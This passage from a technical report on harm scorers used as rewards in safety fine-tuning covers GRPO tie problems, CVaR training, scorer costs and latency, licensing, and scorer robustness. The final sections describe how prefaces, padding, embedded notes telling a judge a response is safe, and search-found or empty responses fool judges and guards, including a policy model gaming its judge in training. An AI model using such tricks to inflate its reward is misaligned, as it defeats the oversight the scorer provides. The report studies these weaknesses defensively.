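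According to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), developers can easily overlook the problem because the loss curve stays smooth while the updates stop having any effect. Counting the groups in which every response gets the same score at each step would reveal it.

Scoring errors create reward differences in some groups whose responses all deserve the same reward. If all eight responses are harmful, A passes at least one of them 83% of the time and B 57% of the time. If exactly one is passed, it gets an advantage of +2.65, although the true rewards would have produced no update.

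Discarding tied groups, as the DAPO method does, saves computation but raises the share of errors among the remaining groups. If every response has a 1% chance of being harmful, about 20% of the groups A scores are untied, and about 69% of those contain a false alarm and no harm that A caught. Among the untied groups B scores, the share is 24%.

General remedies for tied groups did not help in Chen and colleagues' tests. They averaged harmful response rates on three benchmarks with over-refusal on a fourth to get a single error rate. For Qwen3-8B, this was 15.5% with plain GRPO and between 16.1% and 16.5% with three methods designed to deal with ties. Their own method, Beacon, reduced it to 1.9%. Beacon also trains the model directly on a safe reference response to each harmful prompt, so the model can still learn when all eight of its own attempts are harmful. Adding these references raised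 the share of safe responses to harmful prompts during training from 24% to 50%. It also raised over-refusal from 10% to 14%, but adding a reward for useful answers and a KL penalty on harmless prompts cut that to 1.2%. The evaluator was Llama Guard 3, but the final error was nearly the same when GPT-6 (2.1%) or human annotators (1.9%) judged the responses.

Finer grades don't always prevent ties. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the answer and the visible reasoning separately from 1 to 5. The answer counted for three quarters of the reward and the reasoning for one quarter, so a response to a harmful prompt could earn any of 17 values. But eight responses that all get the worst grade, 5, for both parts still tie at a reward of 0. The researchers note that many difficult prompts might always lead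 to unsafe responses, so during training they add a system prompt that asks the model to refuse harmful requests. This makes safe responses more likely. They remove the system prompt for testing.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Developers may care more about the rare disaster than about the average. If 99 responses earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0, the average is 0.99, which hides the failure. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages only the worst fraction of outcomes. For a reward $R$ and a fraction $\alpha$,

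$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R \mid R \le q_\alpha\,]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the value at risk, the threshold below which roughly a fraction $\alpha$ of the rewards fall. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 10,000 responses, CVaR is the average reward of the worst 100. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, used it to train models to avoid toxic text.

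However, the worst 100 are the responses that the scorer rates worst, which may not be the most harmful. With safe/unsafe labels, A gives a reward of 0 to 278 responses, and the program has to pick 100 of them at random. On average, 29 of those 100 are harmful and 71 are false alarms, so this kind of training concentrates mostly on false alarms even though they make up only 2% of all responses. B flags 120 responses, so its worst 100 contain about 75 harmful responses and 25 false alarms. The harmful responses that the scorers miss, 20 under A and 10 under B, get a reward of 1 and cannot enter the worst 100.

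CVaR is 0 under both scorers, as it would be under a perfect one, so it can't be used to tell which scorer is better. Under scorer A, it would stay at 0 even if the model never wrote anything harmful, because A would still flag about 200 of 10,000 harmless responses. The model could then improve its CVaR only by avoiding whatever triggers the false alarms, perhaps by refusing more often.

The standard update formula also fails. Chaudhary and colleagues' version weights each of the worst responses by its reward minus the threshold. Here the reward and threshold are both 0, so there is no update. Their practical algorithm runs PPO on the lowest-scoring part of each batch. It starts with the whole batch and gradually narrows the selection, so that the model first learns from good responses. PPO compares rewards with a learned prediction, so it can still update the model when all the selected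 rewards are tied, but under A most of the selected responses would be harmless.

### What a graded score would change

Both LLM judges and guard models can give a graded score instead of a label. The effect on the trained model then depends on how the scorer ranks the responses it flags. Suppose A and B flag the same responses as before, but now give each a score.

| Ranking of the flagged responses | Harmful responses in A's worst 100 | Harmful responses in B's worst 100 |
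|---|---|---|
| Ties broken at random | 29 | 75 |
| Real harm ranked worst | 80 | 90 |
| False alarms ranked worst | 0 | 70 |

A good ranking would help A far more than B, but a bad one could fill A's worst 100 entirely with false alarms, which is worse than choosing at random. Ranking the flagged responses can't add the harmful responses that were missed, because those scored on the safe side of the threshold. Under GRPO, a missed response with a harm probability of 0.45, for example, would still earn less than a clear refusal to the same prompt, but one with a harm probability of 0.02 would not.

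Graded scores also have a drawback that labels lack, because GRPO magnifies small differences. If seven refusals score 0.98 and an equally good one scores 0.97, the last gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if the scorer had flagged it as harmful. Labels would have given all eight responses the same reward and so wouldn't have changed the model. Dr. GRPO avoids most of the damage because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is only about −0.009.

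Studies of risk-averse training have done little to test their scorers. Chaudhary and colleagues report that their method reduced toxicity on the most toxic prompts more than ordinary RLHF did, but they measured toxicity with an automatic classifier, toxic-bert. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that controls the whole distribution of harm scores and lets developers choose how much weight each part gets, with CVaR as a special case. A learned model produces the scores, so harmful output that the model misses still gets a low harm score.

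Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, come closer to such a test. They trained one model that users can set to different values of $\alpha$, using a learned harm score for one of the tasks, and then had a separate judge, Gemma-4-31B, rate the responses for safety from 0 to 10. The judge broadly confirmed their comparisons. On the harm task, at $\alpha = 0.2$, it preferred the untrained model's responses to the adjustable model's in 0% of comparisons, and those of models trained for a single fixed $\alpha$ in 41.5%. This makes it less likely that the gains appeared only under the original scorer, but it does not measure how much harm that scorer missed or how many of the worst-scored responses were false alarms. The main experiments also used a very small model (70 million parameters) and no training value of $\alpha$ below 0.1, so they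 provide little evidence about the worst 1%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human validation and propose having people score several responses to each prompt, using the average of the worst scores as the measure. Those responses would have to include some that the scorer had rated safe, because these contain the harm it missed.

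## What does each reward call cost, and how long does training wait for it?

Even an accurate scorer costs money and takes time to run. Online training needs new verdicts at every step, so a fraction of a cent or a few seconds per call can add up over a run.

### The bill for one run

Companies that host models charge by the token, and most charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The cost of scoring a run is

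$$C = N \times k \times (t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $N$ is the number of responses, $k$ is the number of calls per response, $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens read and written in each call, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. The run described earlier, with 300 steps of 256 responses, has 76,800 responses to score.

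An LLM judge might read 2,000 tokens (the rubric, the request and the response) and write 300 tokens of reasoning and verdict. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at \$4 per million input tokens and \$20 per million output tokens. At those rates, each call would cost \$0.014 and the run about \$1,075. A small guard might handle 1,000 tokens per call. Fireworks AI charges \$0.10 per million tokens for models under four billion parameters that it does not price individually. At that rate, the run would cost about \$8.

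The table extends the calculation to other scorers. The GPT-6.2 prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The reasoning guard's price comes from *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* on the comparison site AI Model Matrix. The guard's 199 output tokens are the average that Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured at its lowest reasoning setting.

| Scorer | Price per million tokens, in / out | Tokens per call, in / out | Cost of the run |
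|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | \$8 / \$40 | 2,000 / 300 | \$2,150 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$4 / \$20 | 2,000 / 300 | \$1,075 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | \$2 / \$10 | 2,000 / 300 | \$538 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | \$0.10 / \$0.50 | 2,000 / 300 | \$27 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | \$0.075 / \$0.30 | 2,000 / 199 | \$16 |
| One-billion-parameter guard | \$0.10 / \$0.10 | 1,000 in total | \$8 |

Opus 5.5 costs 140 times as much as the guard, but Haiku 5.5, a general model that Anthropic recommends for high-volume classification, costs only 3.5 times as much. OpenAI has sold GPT-6 Luna at the same prices as Haiku. The guard's lower price is therefore a good reason to choose it over a frontier judge but a weak reason to choose it over a cheap general model. The cheap model may judge less accurately, so a developer would need to test it on labelled responses first.

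Long reasoning can cost more than a long rubric. In Kazemi Rad and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrote about 1,600 tokens per call at its highest reasoning setting. If Opus 5.5 wrote that much, each call would cost \$0.04 and the run would cost \$3,072.

These costs are small for a large laboratory, but they grow in proportion to the number of responses. A run of 10,000 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, would produce about 82 million responses. Scoring them would cost about \$1.15 million with Opus 5.5, \$29,000 with Haiku 5.5 and \$8,000 with the guard.

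Prices also vary with time and supplier. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4.1 at \$15 per million input tokens and \$75 per million output tokens, and at those prices the original run would cost \$4,032. CloudPrice's *LlamaGuard 3 8B* lists input prices for Llama Guard 3 8B from \$0.055 to \$0.484 per million tokens, depending on the host, or about \$4 to \$37 for the same run.

### Twenty questions about each response

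A rule-based reward needs many more calls because the judge assesses each proposition separately. With 20 propositions per response, the run takes 1,536,000 calls. At \$0.014 each, they would cost \$21,504, but the real cost should be lower because a yes/no verdict takes about one token. At Opus prices, a call with 2,000 input tokens and one output token costs \$0.00802, so the run costs about \$12,300.

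Nearly all of that money goes to processing the same text again on each call. Prompt caching reduces this expense: the provider stores a processed copy of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later call starts with the same text. For Opus 5.5, stored tokens cost \$0.20 per million to reread instead of \$4. If 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens are fixed instructions and examples, the cost per call falls to \$0.00232 and the cost of the run to about \$3,560. To get this discount, the developer has to put the fixed text first and the response last.

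Storing the text costs 25% more than reading it normally, and the stored copy expires after five minutes unless the customer pays for an hour. This adds little to the total, since storing all 20 prompts again 300 times would cost \$45 even if they expired between steps. Timing matters more, because a call can reuse only what an earlier call has stored. A program that sends every call at once may save little, but it can avoid this by sending one call per proposition first.

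Caching helps less when the judge writes a longer verdict, because the provider doesn't discount output. It would cut the cost of the single-verdict run with Opus only from \$1,075 to \$637.

A cheaper alternative is to put all 20 propositions in one call. If that takes 3,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, each response again costs \$0.014 and the run \$1,075, without any caching. This may reduce accuracy, because the judge no longer gets one narrow question per call. It also generates each answer with its earlier answers in context, so one mistake could influence the next answer.

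Guards can need several calls too. Scoring all four of ShieldGemma's harms would cost about \$31 at the guard price above.

Providers also offer discounts for waiting. Anthropic halves its prices for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests and collects the results later. OpenAI charges 30% less for GPT-6.2 models if it has up to two hours to finish, and 40% less if it has up to eight. An online run of 300 steps would take 25 days if every step took the full two hours, and 100 days if every step took eight. These discounts suit work outside the training loop, such as labelling a fixed set of responses or auditing a finished run with a stronger judge.

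### Scorers on the developer's own processors

A developer who runs an open model pays for processor time instead of tokens. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter per token. Some models activate only part of their network for each token. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has about 21 billion parameters but uses about 3.6 billion per token.

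| Scorer | Active parameters | Tokens per call | Operations per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard | 1 billion | 1,000 | 2 trillion |
| Larger guard | 8 billion | 1,000 | 16 trillion |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, lowest setting | 3.6 billion | 2,199 | 16 trillion |
| Large open judge | 70 billion | 2,300 | 322 trillion |

The reasoning guard needs no more operations than an ordinary guard with eight billion parameters, and the large judge needs 161 times as many as the small guard. But the number of operations doesn't reliably predict how long a call takes. A model can process all its input tokens together, but it writes its output one token at a time, and the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each new token.

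In their tests of REALGUARD, Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 8B wrote about three tokens and took 29 milliseconds per input. GuardReasoner 8B, which is the same size but writes out its reasoning, produced 285 tokens and took 792 milliseconds. That is 27 times as long, though GuardReasoner did only about 1.6 times as much arithmetic if the inputs averaged 500 tokens.

Scoring many responses together narrows this gap because the processor then reads the model's weights once for all of them. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) compares a guard that writes out arguments for both verdicts with a version trained to do the same work in hidden states, the numbers a model passes between its layers. On an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor, the hidden version reached its decision 133 times faster when both processed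 one input at a time, and 23 times faster when they processed 50 at a time. Training produces hundreds of responses at once, so the 50-input comparison is closer to the difference a developer would see.

The eight responses to a prompt all come after the same template and user message, so the software serving a self-hosted scorer can also process that shared text once for the whole group.

The processor time for a small guard costs very little. *BabelSafe* measured 54 milliseconds per response for Llama Guard 3 1B. At that speed, the guard would score the whole run in about 70 minutes on one A100, an older Nvidia processor, which would cost about \$2.30 at a rental price of \$2 an hour. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) estimates costs in the same way, but it combines times from an A100 with the hourly price of a cheaper machine, so its dollar figures are unreliable, though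 its measured times are useful.

### Measured times

Latency is the time from sending a call to receiving the verdict, and throughput is the number of verdicts per second. A scorer with high latency can still have high throughput. For example, one that takes two seconds per call but handles 200 calls at once returns 100 verdicts a second. *GLiGuard* measures latency on single texts and throughput on batches of up to 16.

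Researchers have measured small guards on server processors. The table draws on *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, the multilingual safety benchmark *BabelSafe* (2026), and tests by Liu and colleagues and by Kazemi Rad and colleagues.

| Scorer | Time per input | Setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 41 ms | One A100, one prompt at a time | *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* |
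| Llama Guard 3 1B | 54 ms | One A100, responses | *BabelSafe* |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 60 ms | One A100, one prompt at a time | *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 199 ms | One A100, responses | *BabelSafe* |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 103 ms | One A100, responses | *BabelSafe* |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 29 ms | Eight inputs at a time, processor not named | Liu and colleagues |
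| Llama Guard 3 8B | 830 ms | Four A100s | Kazemi Rad and colleagues |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 792 ms | Eight inputs at a time, processor not named | Liu and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, lowest setting | 8.1 s | Four A100s | Kazemi Rad and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, highest setting | 63.0 s | Four A100s | Kazemi Rad and colleagues |

Reported times for Llama Guard 3 8B range from 29 to 830 milliseconds. Input length, serving software and batch size may all contribute to the difference, so comparisons are safest within a single paper. The 29-millisecond figure is probably an average over a batch of eight inputs. If so, the whole batch took about 0.23 seconds, and each verdict took longer than 29 milliseconds to come back.

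*BabelSafe* also shows that a smaller guard can be slower than a larger one. Qwen3Guard 0.6B took about twice as long as Llama Guard 3 8B, probably because it generates more tokens. Liu and colleagues counted about 12 tokens per input for Qwen3Guard and about three for Llama Guard. A training program that stops after reading the probability of the safety label would avoid most of this difference.

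Confusing latency with throughput can reverse a comparison. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives 26 to 36 milliseconds for GuardReasoner and more than 57 for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, so GuardReasoner looks faster even though it writes out its reasoning and the other two don't. The numbers come from two earlier studies, and the paper treats them as comparable because both studies used an H100. But GuardReasoner writes about 280 tokens per input, so finishing one input in 36 milliseconds would take nearly 8,000 tokens a second in a single stream, far beyond what an H100 can do with a model of that size. The GuardReasoner figure must be an average over many inputs processed together.

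### Paying less for reasoning

The reward uses only the verdict, so generating text that doesn't improve the verdict wastes time. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites an earlier study in which reasoning increased latency by 171% when unrestricted, but by only 35% when limited to one sentence.

Longer reasoning can make verdicts worse, as it did for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on new policies. The model's average F1 across all six of Kazemi Rad and colleagues' tests fell from 90.5 at the lowest reasoning setting to 82.0 at the highest, so a developer would have no reason to use the highest setting on these tasks.

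Two other guards that Liu and colleagues tested, ThinkGuard and YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, write the label before the explanation. They took 38 and 34 milliseconds to write the label and more than a second longer to write the explanation, which a training program can skip. REALGUARD reasons in hidden states. Its eight-billion-parameter version took 57 milliseconds, about a fourteenth of GuardReasoner's time, with no loss of accuracy on responses.

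### The wait at each step

One training step in the example produces 256 responses. The table shows how long the program would wait if it sent them to the scorer one at a time or 64 at a time. The five seconds for a judge from an outside provider is an assumption, and the other times are measurements from the previous table.

| Scorer | Time per call | Step, one at a time | Step, 64 at a time | 300 steps, 64 at a time |
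|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.054 s | 14 s | 0.2 s | 1 minute |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.103 s | 26 s | 0.4 s | 2 minutes |
| Hosted judge | 5 s | 21 minutes | 20 s | 1.7 hours |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, lowest setting | 8.1 s | 35 minutes | 32 s | 2.7 hours |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, highest setting | 63.0 s | 4.5 hours | 4.2 minutes | 21 hours |

Calling a judge one response at a time would make most runs impractical. A judge that takes five seconds per call would add four and a half days to this run. Parallel calls reduce the delay to 1.7 hours, which many developers could accept. A small guard is fast enough to use even one response at a time, adding 69 minutes to the whole run.

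The parallel figures assume that calls don't slow each other down. That is reasonable for a large provider with spare capacity, but calls to a single local processor share its limited capacity. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Scoring 256 responses of 1,000 tokens each with a one-billion-parameter guard takes 512 trillion operations, so one A100 would need at least 1.6 seconds instead of 0.2 seconds. At that speed, the guard would still add only about eight minutes to the run.

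The cost of a delay depends on how many processors sit idle. If each processor rents for \$3 an hour, keeping eight of them waiting 1.7 hours for the judge costs about \$40, far less than the judge's own bill of \$1,075. Keeping 1,000 waiting costs about \$5,000. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 5.5 that generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at twice the price, which would add \$1,075 to this run. That might pay for itself with 1,000 processors waiting, but not with eight.

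### Scoring while the model writes

The program can start scoring before all 256 responses are finished, since a short refusal may be ready long before a detailed answer. If it sends each response to the scorer as soon as that response is complete, most scores come back while the model is still generating the others. Training then waits roughly as long as the last call takes, which cuts the wait for the hosted judge from 20 seconds to about five.

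GRPO also allows scoring to overlap with the update, because a response's advantage depends only on the scores in its group. Once all eight responses to a prompt have scores, the program can start computing that group's contribution to the update.

The model can write the next batch while the scorer works on the current one, which removes almost all of the wait if scoring takes no longer than writing. But the model then writes each batch before the previous batch's scores have changed its parameters, so each update uses responses from a slightly older version of the model. One step of delay should do little harm, since clipping limits each update. A longer delay brings back the weakness of training on a fixed set of responses.

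### The slowest call

Without such an overlap, a step can't finish until the last score arrives, so rare slow calls matter more than the average call time. Suppose 99% of calls take five seconds and 1% take a minute. The average is only 5.55 seconds, but the chance that at least one of a step's 256 calls is slow, making the step take at least a minute, is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. With 20 propositions, a step makes 5,120 calls, and even if only one call in a thousand is slow, 99% of steps contain at least one.

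Long prompts are one cause of slow calls. *Protect* (2025) compares several open models on one H100 with the output limited to two tokens. The models' fastest calls took almost the same time, but their slowest calls differed, mainly because the models need prompt templates of different lengths. A content policy several pages long can therefore increase the delay even when the verdict is a single word.

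The training program usually sets a time limit on each call and tries again if the limit passes. If the second attempt also fails, the program needs a rule for the missing score. Setting the reward to 1 would credit an unchecked response, and setting it to 0 could punish a good one. Either choice could also bias the length of the model's responses, because long responses are more likely to time out. Leaving the response out and calculating the group's mean from the other seven avoids both problems.

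### Rate limits and memory

Providers limit how many requests and tokens a customer may send in a given period. Anthropic sets its limits by usage tier, with higher limits for larger customers. Training tends to run into such limits because it sends calls in bursts. Scoring 256 responses in 20 seconds requires a rate of 768 calls a minute, or about 1.8 million tokens a minute. With 20 propositions per response and a separate call for each, the rate is 15,360 calls a minute. Under a hypothetical limit of 1,000 calls a minute, the 5,120 calls in each step would take more than five minutes, or about 26 hours over the run. Sending each response for scoring as soon as the model finishes it spreads the calls out and makes the limit easier to meet.

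A local scorer has no rate limit, but it takes up memory that the model being trained could use. CloudPrice estimates that Llama Guard 3 8B needs about 19 gigabytes. On an 80-gigabyte processor, that leaves less memory for generating responses in parallel, which can slow generation, usually the longest part of a training step. A 70-billion-parameter judge needs about 140 gigabytes for its weights alone at 16 bits each, so it requires at least two such processors to itself. A one-billion-parameter guard needs only two or three gigabytes and can normally share a processor with the model being trained. The program can also load a larger scorer only when it is needed, but then it has to move the weights back and forth at every step.

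Serving software can take up far more memory than a model's weights require. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* reports memory use of up to 78 gigabytes for GuardReasoner, although the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model fill only about 16. The software probably reserved the rest to process many inputs at once, and a developer running the model on a shared processor would have to lower that reservation.

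### A judge that changes during the run

A provider can replace a hosted model during a training run. Some model names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on OpenAI's price list, identify a fixed version. Others, such as chat-latest on the same list, appear to refer to whichever version is current. The second kind is a poor choice for a reward because the standard for harm could change between training steps.

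GRPO cancels a uniform change in the judge's strictness only if the same version of the judge scores the whole group. If the old version scores four of the eight responses and the new version scores the other four, the advantages partly reflect which version judged each response. The weights in a rule-based reward may also not suit the new judge, because they were fit to the old judge's probabilities.

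Developers can detect a change in a hosted judge by scoring the same few hundred responses at regular intervals. With Opus 5.5, checking 200 responses costs \$2.80. Providers eventually retire even fixed versions, and OpenAI already marks gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 as deprecated, so a later team may not be able to repeat the run. A guard model stays the same for as long as the developer keeps a downloaded copy of its weights.

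### Permission to train on the verdicts

Contracts may rule out a scorer that is affordable and fast enough. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models, with a narrow exception for classifiers that the customer kept private. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to train competing models. Neither company's terms mentioned harm rewards. A harm score is still output, and its purpose is to change the new model's behaviour, though a developer could argue that it differs from text the new model imitates. Academic groups have used GPT-4o and Claude as judges in training, but that doesn't establish that a company selling a rival chatbot may do so. Such a company would need to read the current terms or ask for written permission.

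Open models also come with conditions, though usually lighter ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict training on the output. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence lets developers use the output of Llama Guard 3 1B to improve other models, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". Read literally, that rule would cover a chatbot trained on the guard's verdicts.

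## How easily does wording change the verdict?

If rewording a response changes its score, the model being trained can earn more reward without becoming safer. Researchers have tested fixed scorers for this by altering responses of known harmfulness and checking whether the verdict changes. These tests can't show whether a model would find the same weaknesses during training, but they take little compute, and a developer can run them before choosing a scorer.

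The altered responses test for three weaknesses in a scorer. Its score may change with the response's style (tone, format or length). It may follow instructions in the response about how to judge. A search program may also be able to find text, often odd-looking, that reliably produces the wrong verdict.

A general judge should be more likely to follow instructions embedded in a response, because it was trained to follow instructions and the response appears in the same prompt as the real ones. An ordinary guard is trained to return a label whatever the conversation contains. An open-weight guard should be more vulnerable to automated search for wording that changes its verdict, since anyone who downloads it can measure exactly how each edit affects the score, while a hosted judge returns only verdicts and its provider charges for them. Style could mislead either model, because safe responses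 often include apologies in both kinds of training data.

### Changes of tone and format

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested judges and guards on the same 600 responses, half of them harmful and half refusals. They added a fixed passage before or after each response without changing the response itself, so any harmful content remained. The table shows the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe" for two of their nine additions, an opening refusal and a preface claiming an educational purpose. The last column shows how often a scorer's verdicts varied when it read identical text three times.

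| Scorer | Opening refusal | Educational preface | Variation on identical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

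Scorers differ more within each type than between types. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one guard, Llama Guard 4, have a serious weakness, while the verdicts of another judge and the reasoning guard barely change. The preface that misled Llama Guard 4 most had little effect on GPT-4o-mini. Neither of these two changed its verdict on any of the 17 harmful responses about malware and hacking. GPT-4o-mini's errors were most common on disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because a framing sentence fits into prose more easily than into code.

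Both additions in the table make a claim about the response as well as changing its tone. Additions that changed only the tone altered 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Some helped, such as a moralising ending that led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 harmful responses it had missed, without missing any it had caught before. Human annotators checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed that 90 were errors by the scorer. The general judges were small or mid-sized models, so the results don't show how a frontier judge would do.

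Rewriting the whole response can have a larger effect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model restyle 100 responses, half of them harmful. A human annotator agreed with the original labels on at least 99% of the rewritten versions. They also added text to the responses. The table gives the share of harmful responses that each scorer missed. The first four scorers are classifiers built to detect harm, and Selene Mini is Atla's eight-billion-parameter model, trained as a general-purpose judge.

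| Scorer | Original | Told as a story | With a note telling the scorer it is safe | With harmless passages before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 6% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 2% | 100% |
| Selene Mini 8B | 6% | not tested | 90% | 42% |

With only 50 harmful responses, each one counts for two percentage points, so WildGuard's rise on stories amounts to five responses. WildGuard clearly failed on padded responses, because it labelled them all safe. The added passages read like refusals, so tone may have contributed as well as length. Length does matter, though, because the HarmBench classifier coped with short passages but missed 94% of the harmful responses when the added text was long enough.

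WildGuard was the most accurate of the four guards on the original responses but the least accurate on the padded ones. A high F1 score on ordinary responses is therefore poor evidence that a guard will resist manipulation. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) similarly found that judges that agreed more closely with human annotators weren't reliably more robust.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant gave 11 general models pairs of responses and asked which was safer. In one test, the responses differed only in that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. Command R usually chose the other version, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference. When the pairs came from two different chatbots, adding apologies to one chatbot's responses shifted its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Lengthening the responses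 without changing their meaning had little effect. The order of the two responses mattered even more than apologies, but a judge that scores one response at a time avoids that problem.

Ordinary paraphrasing can also change a small guard's score. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports an example in which a guard gave two short refusals with the same meaning safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41. Under GRPO, a gap like that would train the model to prefer one phrasing of a refusal.

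In one study, researchers had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses and counted how often at least one paraphrase reversed the guard's label. This happened for less than 1% of the responses that the guard had confidently labeled safe. Among those it had confidently labeled unsafe, it happened for 75% with Llama Guard 3 1B and 53% with ShieldGemma 2B. These reversals, from "unsafe" to "safe", are the dangerous ones. The percentages for unsafe responses may be imprecise, since round figures such as 75% and 50% in the results suggest that there were few such responses. A response with more paraphrases also has more chances to be counted, because one reversal is enough.

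### Text that addresses the scorer

The note in Eiras and colleagues' test claimed that the response was safe and told the scorer how to answer. It barely affected the four guards, but it raised the share of harmful responses that Selene Mini missed from 6% to 90%. This fits the expectation that general judges are more likely than guards to follow such instructions, though the evidence comes from only one small judge.

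The note's instruction to pass everything doesn't fully explain the result, because following it would have eliminated Selene Mini's false alarms. They rose from 16% to 90%, so it got nearly every response wrong. The note and the judge's rubric gave the same answer word opposite meanings, and the judge may have detected the harm but used the wrong word to report it. Used as a reward, those verdicts would favour harmful responses over harmless ones.

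Not all scorers react this way. When Lee and colleagues added claims of safety to harmful responses, Jev's verdicts rarely changed. Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of harm and found that general judges don't follow every instruction either.

Reasoning guards are harder to classify because they read and follow a policy, as a general judge does. In one test, OpenAI checked whether a user's message could make the model say a phrase that its main instructions allowed only under a secret condition. Higher scores mean better resistance to such messages.

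| Size | gpt-oss-safeguard | Original gpt-oss model |
|---|---|---|
| 120 billion parameters | 0.728 | 0.780 |
| 20 billion parameters | 0.512 | 0.639 |

OpenAI measured these scores in chat, not while the models were classifying text, so they don't show how often an embedded instruction would change a harm verdict. But fine-tuning the models as classifiers appears to have made them easier to hijack, which is a reason to test this. OpenAI has no explanation for the drop in scores. The smaller model was steady in Zhou and colleagues' test, but none of their additions gave the scorer an instruction, so the test doesn't show whether the model would resist one.

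### Inputs found by search

Searches for misleading text have succeeded against both guard models and judges. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that found a single prefix that made a guard model pass harmful responses. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, describes JudgeDeceiver, which used optimisation to find text that misleads a judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks on judges and found serious weaknesses across a range of tasks. It is reasonable to infer that open guards are more exposed than judges, but none of these studies measured this by running the same search against both.

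Some inputs that fool a judge are so simple that a model can find them by chance. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that reward a response if it agrees with a reference answer. They noticed the problem when a model in training began to earn rewards for responses that contained no answer. They then tested ten such empty responses on five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. Three existing judges built for this task averaged between 1.1% and 14.3%, although one accepted a particular empty response 87% of the time on one set. An automatic search found similar inputs that also worked.

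An empty response contains no harm, so a harm scorer should pass it. The finding matters for harm rewards mainly because developers often combine them with a helpfulness score from a judge, and that judge could have the same weakness.

### Whether larger scorers resist better

Larger models have not been shown to be reliably more robust to changes in wording. In the paraphrase tests, the reversal rate for confident "unsafe" labels fell from 75% in the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 to 50% in the eight-billion-parameter version. In IBM's Granite Guardian family, it rose from 36% at two billion parameters to 60% at eight billion. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that larger judges usually agreed better with people but weren't consistently more robust.

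Zhao and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model rarely accepted an empty response, but it hardly agreed with human graders. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters agreed well with human graders and made fairly few false acceptances. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted empty responses more often than those two. One possible reason, which the survey of attacks attributes to earlier research, is that a capable judge tends to solve the problem itself instead of assessing the answer it was given. Judging harm doesn't require solving a problem, so larger harm judges may not have this problem.

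### Controlling what the scorer reads

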